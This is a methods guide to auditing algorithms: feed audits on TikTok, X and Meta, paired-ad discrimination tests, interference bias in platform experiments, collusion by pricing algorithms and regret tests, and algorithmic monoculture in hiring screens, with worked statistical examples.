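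Changing the age, gender or location had no consistent effect across all personas. Of the 252 effects tested, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests suggest that X's response to these signals varies between personas, but there were too few accounts to tell which effects are real.

The For You feed also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking. X has rewritten its recommender since 2024, so the study is more useful as a model for future audits than as a description of X today.

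### Sock puppets, donated data or a panel

The best method depends on whether the auditor wants to know what causes something or how common it is. Sock-puppet accounts can show whether stating a younger age changes a feed, but not how many teenagers saw a harmful video.

| Method | What it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Does one signal, such as age or viewing history, change the feed? | How often real people have that experience |
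| Data donation | What did these users see or watch? | People who don't volunteer, and often the cause |
| Panel of real users with two feeds recorded | How does the algorithmic feed differ from a chronological one for the same people? | Groups missing from the panel, and long-term effects on taste |
| Counterfactual bots | Does following recommendations lead somewhere different from a real person's choices? | Earlier influence of the recommender on those choices |

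Clément Henin, a researcher quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), argues that only people who are keen on auditing will install a browser plug-in to donate their data. Henin prefers to use the personal data that EU law lets users download from a service, provided the auditor can assemble a representative sample. But a download may list the videos someone watched and omit the ones they scrolled past, so the auditor should inspect an example file before recruiting volunteers.

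*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of 806 American Twitter users whose algorithmic and chronological feeds were recorded simultaneously in February 2023. About 77% of the panel leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning members with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 of these 376 people's chronological feeds and in 179 of their algorithmic feeds.

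The algorithm generally made right-leaning accounts more visible. This advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and whether it was verified. That suggests the algorithm rewarded certain behaviour and connections more than political views themselves, though a correlation can't prove it. Only a randomised experiment on real users could establish how the algorithm affects them.

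### Paired advertisements

Who sees an ad depends on the advertiser's targeting, rivals' bids and the platform's predictions. To isolate the effect of the predictions, an auditor can run two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and goal, and vary only the content.

Meta's auction shows why this works. For each person, Meta calculates an advertisement's total value as

$$\text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score},$$

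where the action rate is the estimated probability that the person will, for example, click. Suppose two job advertisements both bid $10 per click for the same woman, and the best rival has a total value of 0.20. If Meta estimates a 3% chance that she will click on the cashier job and a 1% chance for the lumber job, their values are 0.30 and 0.10, ignoring quality. She can see the cashier job but not the lumber job. Both faced the same rival, so the rival can't explain the difference between them.

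Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) developed the method on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. They targeted their job advertisements identically, but the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. They also made "male" and "female" images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the two kinds of image to different audiences, so its software must have classified the images itself and not simply learned from viewers' reactions.

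Budget has to be equal within a pair because it affects delivery too. When Ali and colleagues ran one advertisement with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) took qualifications into account when comparing ads for real jobs, because a platform might defend a skewed audience by saying that one group is better qualified. It still found a gender skew on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn.

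In 2022 Meta settled a US government case over housing advertisements and agreed to reduce such skews. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts bids while an advertisement runs, to make its audience more like the group of users eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), using 36 pairs, half to measure race and half gender. Each pair was one advertisement run twice, once with the system on and once with it off. The two copies went to separate but similar audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other.

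The racial mix differed from the eligible audience by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 race tests without the system, and by less than 10 points in every case with it. The auditors had to estimate the eligible mix from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on, so those advertisements were bound to look close to it. But the raw figures also changed. The audience for a hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

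The system made delivery fairer, but it also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person by 12%. It had much less effect when the auditors labelled the hair-product advertisement as employment or credit, categories that the settlement doesn't cover. With those labels, the audience was still 55–60% Black.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's target because it counts views rather than people. Showing a job once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

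Paired tests don't measure the whole skew in an ordinary campaign, where rivals' bids also affect who sees the advertisements. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a US state agency's Google Search advertisements for a small-business website. Over 31 weeks, men accounted for 55.0% of the views in a campaign set to maximise clicks, counting only users whose gender Google had inferred. A campaign set to maximise useful visits to the website had no consistent skew.

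The agency then split its budget equally between campaigns for men and women. Men's share of views fell to 52.2%, but each view cost more. These campaigns excluded users of unknown gender, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Including those users made the campaigns cheaper, but men's share was then 54.7%, with a margin of error of more than one percentage point at a confidence level of at least 95%. Corpus and Koenecke therefore have little evidence that this version reduced the skew in views.

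### Signs that an audit has gone wrong

Unrealistic accounts tend to get feeds that are much more uniform than real people's. The TikTok accounts each had a single interest and used a desktop browser, though most people use the app. An auditor can compare the sock puppets' feeds with a few feeds donated by real users before scaling up.

If every group's feed changes on the same day, the cause is probably a change to the platform's algorithm or a news event. Running all groups at the same time protects the comparison between them from such changes, but the result may not hold later. The *Wall Street Journal*'s automated accounts on TikTok ended up in "rabbit holes" of similar videos, but AlgorithmWatch reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment within months and found no such effect. TikTok may have changed in between, or the two experiments may have measured different things.

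Locked accounts, requests for verification and missing sessions suggest that the platform has detected the bots. Detection is most damaging if it removes more accounts from one group than from another. Morosini and colleagues randomised session times, added pauses between actions and checked that losses were similar across their groups.

Classifier errors can hide a real difference or create a false one. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of diet videos and wrongly flags 5% of others. A true rise from 10% to 12% then looks like a rise from 13.5% to 15.2%, and the auditor needs about 790 accounts per group to detect it instead of 450. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of other videos in one group's feed and 7% in the other's, a 1.8-point gap appears even when both feeds contain 10% diet videos. People should therefore check the classifier's labels on a sample from each group, without knowing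 which group each video came from. Solarova and colleagues dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, after their feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that both the model and the human checkers struggled to label.

An audit that makes sense in one country may be hard to interpret in another. When Escher and colleagues repeated their audit in Algeria, they expected French videos to crowd out local ones, as Russian videos had in Kyrgyz searches. Instead, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers couldn't interpret the result because they didn't know what Algerian families were worried about.

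## Measure effects when users and algorithms respond to one another

An online marketplace has 100 sellers who each make 50 sales a week. It tests a new ranking that moves half of the sellers, chosen at random, higher in the search results. The treated sellers now make 60 sales each and the untreated ones 40, a 50% advantage (60 / 40 = 1.5). But buyers still buy 5,000 items a week in total. If every seller got the new ranking, nobody would move ahead of anybody else, and each would make 50 sales again.

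The randomisation worked, but the test failed because of interference, which means that treating one participant changes the outcomes of others. The test was meant to estimate the average outcome if everyone is treated minus the average if nobody is, which here is 50 − 50 = 0. It measured 60 − 40 = 20 because the untreated sellers were losing customers to the treated ones. A smaller test barely helps, because if only 10 sellers are treated and each still gains 10 sales, the other 90 drop to about 48.9 each and the test shows a 23% advantage.

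Interference can also hide a real effect. When two recommendation algorithms run side by side, each usually trains on data from both groups of users, so data gathered through the new algorithm also improves the old one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". While only a few users have the new algorithm, creators also have no reason to adapt their posts to it, and good posts may not reach enough people to go viral. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), small tests therefore often underrate the new algorithm.

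An auditor can measure how strongly users' data affects other users' recommendations. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) define a recommender's stability for one user as the largest change in that user's recommendations when the data of up to a fixed number of other users changes. If ten coordinated accounts can replace a stranger's dog videos with political ones, the recommender is easy to manipulate. To measure stability exactly, the auditor needs to retrain the system on altered data, which isn't possible with sock puppets on a live platform.

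### Randomise larger units

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups of participants who compete mainly with each other. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) tested this on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. They grouped listings that users tended to view in the same search session, since those probably compete for the same guests. They then randomised listings individually in a quarter of the groups and randomised each remaining group as a whole.

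The treatment raised the fee that guests paid to book with long-standing hosts, while the control lowered it. When individual listings were randomised, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing (on a scale that Airbnb disguised). Holtz and colleagues estimate that 32.6% of this reduction was interference, as guests moved from listings with the higher fee to those with the lower one. Removing it leaves a reduction of about 0.14 bookings per listing. The true bias may be larger, because guests also compare listings from different groups.

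Larger units make an experiment less precise. If 10,000 listings form groups of 100 and the correlation within groups is 0.05, the correction used earlier for sock puppets multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The experiment then has the precision of about 1,700 independent listings. In a second Airbnb test, on price suggestions to hosts, Holtz and colleagues estimated that interference made up 54% of the measured effect, but they couldn't distinguish that share from zero.

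Randomising whole cities removes more of the interference but leaves few units to compare. A company can instead switch an entire market between the old and new versions at random times, though one period's effects may carry over into the next. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) proposes showing all items to everyone, with treated items near the top for some searches and untreated items near the top for others. That design assumes users don't affect one another.

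Video platforms often run tests that isolate groups of viewers and creators, so that one group of viewers sees only one group of creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this isolation at Snap by giving every group the same algorithm, so any difference came from the isolation itself. With 10% of viewers in the test, cutting the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but companies run these tests mainly to learn about new content.

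A larger platform doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a viewer always gets the best match among $n$ available posts, and isolation leaves a share $p$ of them. If outstanding matches are fairly common, as in what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, the expected loss in quality is

$$L = 1 - p^{1/\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the loss is about 21%, however many posts the platform has. If match quality instead follows an exponential distribution, the loss falls from about 24% with 10,000 posts to 16% with a million.

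An outside auditor can rarely run such experiments but may have to judge one that a company cites. The auditor should ask which units the company randomised, what share it treated and whether the total changed. In the marketplace example, an auditor could have found the mistake by checking the total of 5,000 sales.

### Three experiments on Meta's platforms

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff changed the feeds of consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random sample a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not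 change significantly.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), participants saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation didn't change, but they knew less about the news, because most of the reshared news had come from trustworthy sources.

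*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which tested the echo chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what users saw. Sources from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically neutral sources filled much of the gap. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, and seven changed by 0.03 standard deviations or less.

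These are good measurements of small effects, but small effects can still matter. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated in 2022 that Americans' hostility towards the opposing party grew by about 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but an effect of 0.03 would match about a year of that growth.

The experiments also changed participants' feeds while nearly all their friends kept the old ones. If everyone's feed changed, people would share different posts and argue about different things, and politicians might write differently. These effects could be larger or smaller than the effect of changing one person's feed. Nyhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effects of the years participants had already spent on Facebook.

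### Emergency changes during the experiment

Meta was changing its algorithm while Guess and colleagues were testing it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. These measures affected the algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues used as their control, but their study did not report them.

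Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures might matter. If the chronological share is 100, the algorithmic share was 59.1, and without a 24% cut it would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

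The calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates don't match exactly. It also attributes the whole drop to Meta's measures. Bagchi and colleagues say the changes affect the experiment's validity. The changes do affect the validity of any conclusion about Facebook's normal algorithm, but the randomised comparison is still valid for the algorithm that ran that autumn. Bagchi and colleagues didn't measure attitudes, so their data can't show whether the null results on polarisation would have been different.

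The academics registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. The public still doesn't know the timing and effect of most of the 63 measures. An auditor who works with a platform should therefore require a dated log of every significant ranking change during the study, including changes to the control group's feed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

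A browser extension lets researchers change a feed without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used one to rerank X's For You feed during the 2024 US presidential campaign. When a participant opened the feed, a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these kinds counted as hostile.

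Of the 1,256 participants, 727 were in an experiment that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in one that added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed. After three days of baseline measurements, the changes ran for seven days.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the published version, reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

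Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of growth in partisan animosity in the United States. The comparison makes a two-degree shift sound larger than it is, and both intervals come close to zero. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which makes a chance result less likely. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because the final survey was the day after the experiment ended.

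The extension was much more precise than Meta's intervention, and it reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91%. In the Meta study, Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, and uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. If X itself adopted the extension's reranking, people who write hostile posts would lose readers and might change what they write. The extension experiment couldn't measure that response because the writers' other readers still saw the posts.

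### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta studies only removed the algorithm for people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both removing and introducing it, without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had started on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one.

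The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive values for the political attitudes mean a move in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.081) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 (p = 0.016) | +0.04 (p = 0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (p = 0.026) | 0.00 (p = 0.992) |
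| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (p = 0.007) | +0.01 (p = 0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 (p = 0.824) | 0.00 (p = 0.883) |

A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The asymmetry needs its own check, because two effects don't necessarily differ when one is significant and the other isn't. If switching off exactly reversed the effect of switching on, the two figures for combined attitudes would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 calculated from the published results. Chance would produce a sum that far from zero less than 1% of the time, so the effects were unequal.

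The accounts that people followed could explain this. People switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Following such an account has a lasting effect because its posts also appear in the chronological feed. When Gauthier and colleagues examined participants' chronological feeds at the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

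Most people who started on the algorithmic feed had probably followed accounts through it long before the study. Switching it off did not undo those follows, so the algorithm still partly influenced both randomised groups. This could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that people who chose a chronological feed differed from other users. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may contribute. An auditor could separate the explanations by switching the algorithm off for a group of users and, for a random half of them, also hiding posts from accounts they had followed through its recommendations. If those accounts are the cause, attitudes should change more in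 that half.

The results also depend on the period. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed. It found that, before Elon Musk bought the company, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) randomly restricted users to one of the two timelines and found that the algorithmic one contained less news, but that this news was less extreme and slightly more reliable.

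None of these experiments switched everyone at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models that case and estimates that a universal chronological feed would cut activity by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but increase it in about a third of months. In the model, users see only prominent accounts they have already retweeted, so the model omits the discovery of new accounts, which was central to Gauthier and colleagues' result.

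### Performative power

A regulator may want to know how far a platform could move its users, whatever it has done so far. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define this as *Performative Power*:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

$U$ is the set of participants and $F$ is the set of actions open to the platform. For each participant $u$, $z(u)$ is the current behaviour of interest and $z_f(u)$ is what that behaviour would be if the platform took action $f$. For each action, the formula averages the distance between $z(u)$ and $z_f(u)$ over all participants. It then takes the largest of these averages.

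Suppose a shopping site could get 12 of 100 shoppers to buy something else by moving one product down the results page. If we count a changed purchase as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, the site's performative power over purchases is at least 0.12. It's higher if some other adjustment to the page would change more purchases.

Feed experiments give similar lower bounds on performative power. For people who had chosen X's chronological feed, the 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts implies a performative power of at least about 0.04 over that behaviour, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.07. The power can be above zero even when an experiment finds no average effect. If a new feed moves 10 of 100 users one unit to the left and 10 one unit to the right, the average opinion stays the same, but the average distance moved is 0.2 units.

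In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most performative power, while competition and alternatives outside the market reduce it. An auditor can estimate performative power without deciding who competes with whom, which is often the most disputed step in competition cases. Someone still has to choose which user behaviour and which platform actions count. A high figure is not evidence of harm, because a platform that could persuade a third of its users to get vaccinated would also score highly.

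### Pricing algorithms that respond to each other

Users take days or weeks to adapt to an algorithm, but one shop's pricing software can respond to another's within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each seller's program keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit for every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time goes on. It then updates the table with the profit it makes.

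In the main simulation, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. The programs exchanged no messages and were not told to cooperate, yet they settled on prices that usually earned them 70–90% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring over competitive ones.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the old price over the next several periods. The response made the original cut unprofitable, which is how human cartels punish cheating. This pattern is stronger evidence of collusion than the high price alone, which could also come from programs that had failed to learn to undercut.

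However, learning took hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one. The two sellers also used the same kind of algorithm in a stable market.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations with poor results might be keener to buy the software, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to estimate the software's effect.

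In the 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at those without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. An auditor who tested one station's software against a rival without it would have missed this increase.

Margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which fits the idea that the programs were learning. But Assad and colleagues couldn't inspect it. A simple rule that matches every price cut within minutes could also keep prices high, because neither station can win customers by cutting first.

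### Regret as an audit test

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs only one seller's data. It checks for regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by pricing differently while everyone else's prices stayed the same.

Suppose a shop pays $4 for an item and sells 20 a day at $10, the same price as its rival. At $9 it would have taken some of the rival's customers and sold 30, and at $8 it would have sold 35.

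| Price | Sales per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | $120 |
| $9 | 30 | $150 |
| $8 | 35 | $140 |

The regret is $150 − $120 = $30 a day. A competing seller would have taken that $30, but a colluding seller leaves it because undercutting would start a price war. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations should therefore fail this test.

Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version called calibrated regret, which calculates regret separately for each price the seller charged. Suppose the shop charges $10 for five days, when $9 would have earned $30 more each day, then charges a very profitable lower price for five more days. Ordinary regret could be zero, because no single price might have earned more over all ten days. But calibrated regret includes the extra $150 the shop would have earned by charging $9 instead of $10 on the first five days.

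The auditor can't see what would have happened at $9, so the seller's software has to try other prices at random and record the probability of each. If a random 5% of customers see $9 and buy a total of 1.5 items a day, the auditor multiplies by 20 and estimates that all customers would have bought 30. Estimates for rarely tried prices need a lot of data, and the experiments must be independent of the rival's. If both shops test higher prices at the same moments, each will wrongly conclude that customers don't mind paying more.

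The auditor may not know the seller's costs either, so Hartline and colleagues let a seller pass if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost. In the example, a shop that paid $7 per item would earn $60 a day at either $10 or $9, and less at $8, so it would have no regret. If $7 is plausible, the shop passes even though it pays $4. An auditor who can see the supplier's invoices should use them to narrow the range of plausible costs.

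### High prices without regret

A seller can pass the test and still help keep prices high. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can end up far above the competitive level, even if neither seller threatens the other, when one seller uses any algorithm that learns to avoid regret and a second then chooses its prices to profit from that algorithm.

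In an invented example, buyers will pay up to $10 and choose the cheaper of two shops, which have no costs and set prices in whole dollars. Shop B charges $5 half the time and $10 the other half, at random. Shop A's best response is always to charge $9, which wins half the buyers and earns $4.50 per buyer on average. Charging $4 would undercut B every time but earn only $4 per buyer. Shop A therefore has no regret, yet buyers pay $7 on average, compared with $1 if the shops competed fully.

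Shop B earns $2.50 per buyer. With A's price fixed at $9, B could have earned $8 by always charging $8, so it has a regret of $5.50 and fails the test. B doesn't switch to $8 because A would soon learn to charge less. An auditor who tests only Shop A would miss the problem, so a regulator should test every large seller in the market.

Prices can be high even if every seller passes. Two petrol stations at opposite ends of a town can both charge well above cost without regret if their customers won't drive across town to save a few cents. A seller may also fail the test because its software is bad at setting prices. Competition law in the United States and the EU generally treats high prices as a cartel only if firms agreed or coordinated in some way. A failed test is therefore a good reason to demand the software, its training records and the firm's messages to competitors, but it doesn't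 prove that the firm broke the law.

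## Measure refusals across several lenders or employers

Petrol stations with similar pricing software can all charge the same high price, and lenders with similar models can all refuse the same people. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. To measure its effects, an auditor has to compare how different firms treat the same people.

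### Why firms settle on one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own method or by a more accurate shared algorithm. They proved that both firms may sensibly choose the shared algorithm and yet hire weaker candidates than if each had used its own method.

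Suppose that only one of three candidates is any good (the numbers are invented). A firm's own method ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, second 20% and last 30%. The shared algorithm does better, with 60%, 16% and 24%. If both firms use their own methods, the first to choose hires the good candidate with probability 0.5. If it misses, the second firm finds the good candidate with probability 0.6: 0.5 for a first place, plus 0.1 for a second place behind the person already hired. The chance that either firm hires the good candidate is

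$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.80.$$

If both use the shared algorithm, they hire its top two, and the chance is only 0.60 + 0.16 = 0.76. But neither firm gains by returning to its own method. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | Rival uses its own method | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 40% | 37% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 47% | 38% |

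Whatever the rival does, the shared algorithm is the better choice, so both firms end up with 38% when they could have had 40%.

### Count the people whom every firm refuses

Kleinberg and Raghavan were concerned with the quality of firms' decisions. To measure what happens to applicants, an auditor can take four steps:

1. Link each person's applications to different firms, for instance through a coded identity number.
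2. Group people by how many comparable applications they made.
3. In each group, calculate the share whom every firm refused. This is the rate of systemic rejection.
4. Compare it with the share that would result if the firms' decisions were independent.

If two lenders each refuse 40% of applicants, independent decisions would leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% without a loan, while identical decisions would leave 40%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the share of applicants refused by every lender by the share expected if the decisions were independent. If 30% of applicants are refused by both lenders, the ratio is 30/16, or about 1.9. In the paper's experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, raised it only sometimes.

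A year later, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial products. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improving one system did little to fix these shared failures. When a company's system improved, on average only 10% of its corrections were on items that both rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

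Humans can also fail on the same cases. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with models that classify skin images, the doctors' results overlapped more than the models' did. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that firms decided independently before they bought software.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of real hiring decisions across employers. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that sells screening algorithms. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The access agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information but not veto the findings.

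Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score at least 0.5. Employers make the final decision, but a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, so a human probably never considers most applicants pymetrics doesn't recommend.

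Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the usual threshold of 0.8, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide a problem, as in this invented example:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black applicants' rate divided by white applicants' |
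|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Position 2 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 102 of 200 | 0.93 |

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Position 1, where 51% of all applicants succeed, the test is

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.42}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.49 \times (1/100 + 1/100)}} \approx 2.5,$$

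which is above the usual cutoff of 1.96. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. For Black applicants, 772 positions qualified. Some of these would fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the failures to at most 5%.

After the correction, 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6% rather than 17.6% without it. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. Adverse impact against Asian applicants was less common, at 5.3% of positions, but affected more applications because more Asian people applied.

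Such a result is a reason to investigate an employer but doesn't prove it broke the law, since the employer may be able to justify the test. Nearly 60% of applicants didn't state their race, which left too few people to analyze in many positions. An auditor should still insist on figures for each position. The official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers, which would have hidden most of what Bommasani and colleagues found.

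### Ten applications and no recommendation

Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) received no recommendation. Because the group is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Of the roughly 36,000 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and this rate is much more certain because the group is much larger.

It is tempting to compare these figures with a simple calculation. On average, pymetrics didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, so ten independent decisions would all go against an applicant with probability

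$$0.418^{10} \approx 0.00016,$$

or 0.016%. But this number is too low to be a fair baseline because some people apply mostly to positions with high rejection rates. Suppose half of the applicants choose ten positions that each reject 20%, and the other half choose ten that each reject 63.6%. The average is still 41.8%. Almost nobody in the first half fails everywhere, but 1.08% of the second half do, which makes 0.54% overall. That is about 33 times the simple figure, although every decision is independent.

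Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the rejection rates of the positions that each person actually chose:

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j \in J_i} f_j.$$

Here $J_i$ is the set of positions to which person $i$ applied, and $f_j$ is the share of applicants that position $j$ rejects. The formula multiplies these rejection rates for each person and averages the results over all $N$ people. The observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

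The most likely reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so the same measurements go into every model. Also, 42 models served more than one company, and a shared model gives an applicant the same score at each company. However, few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

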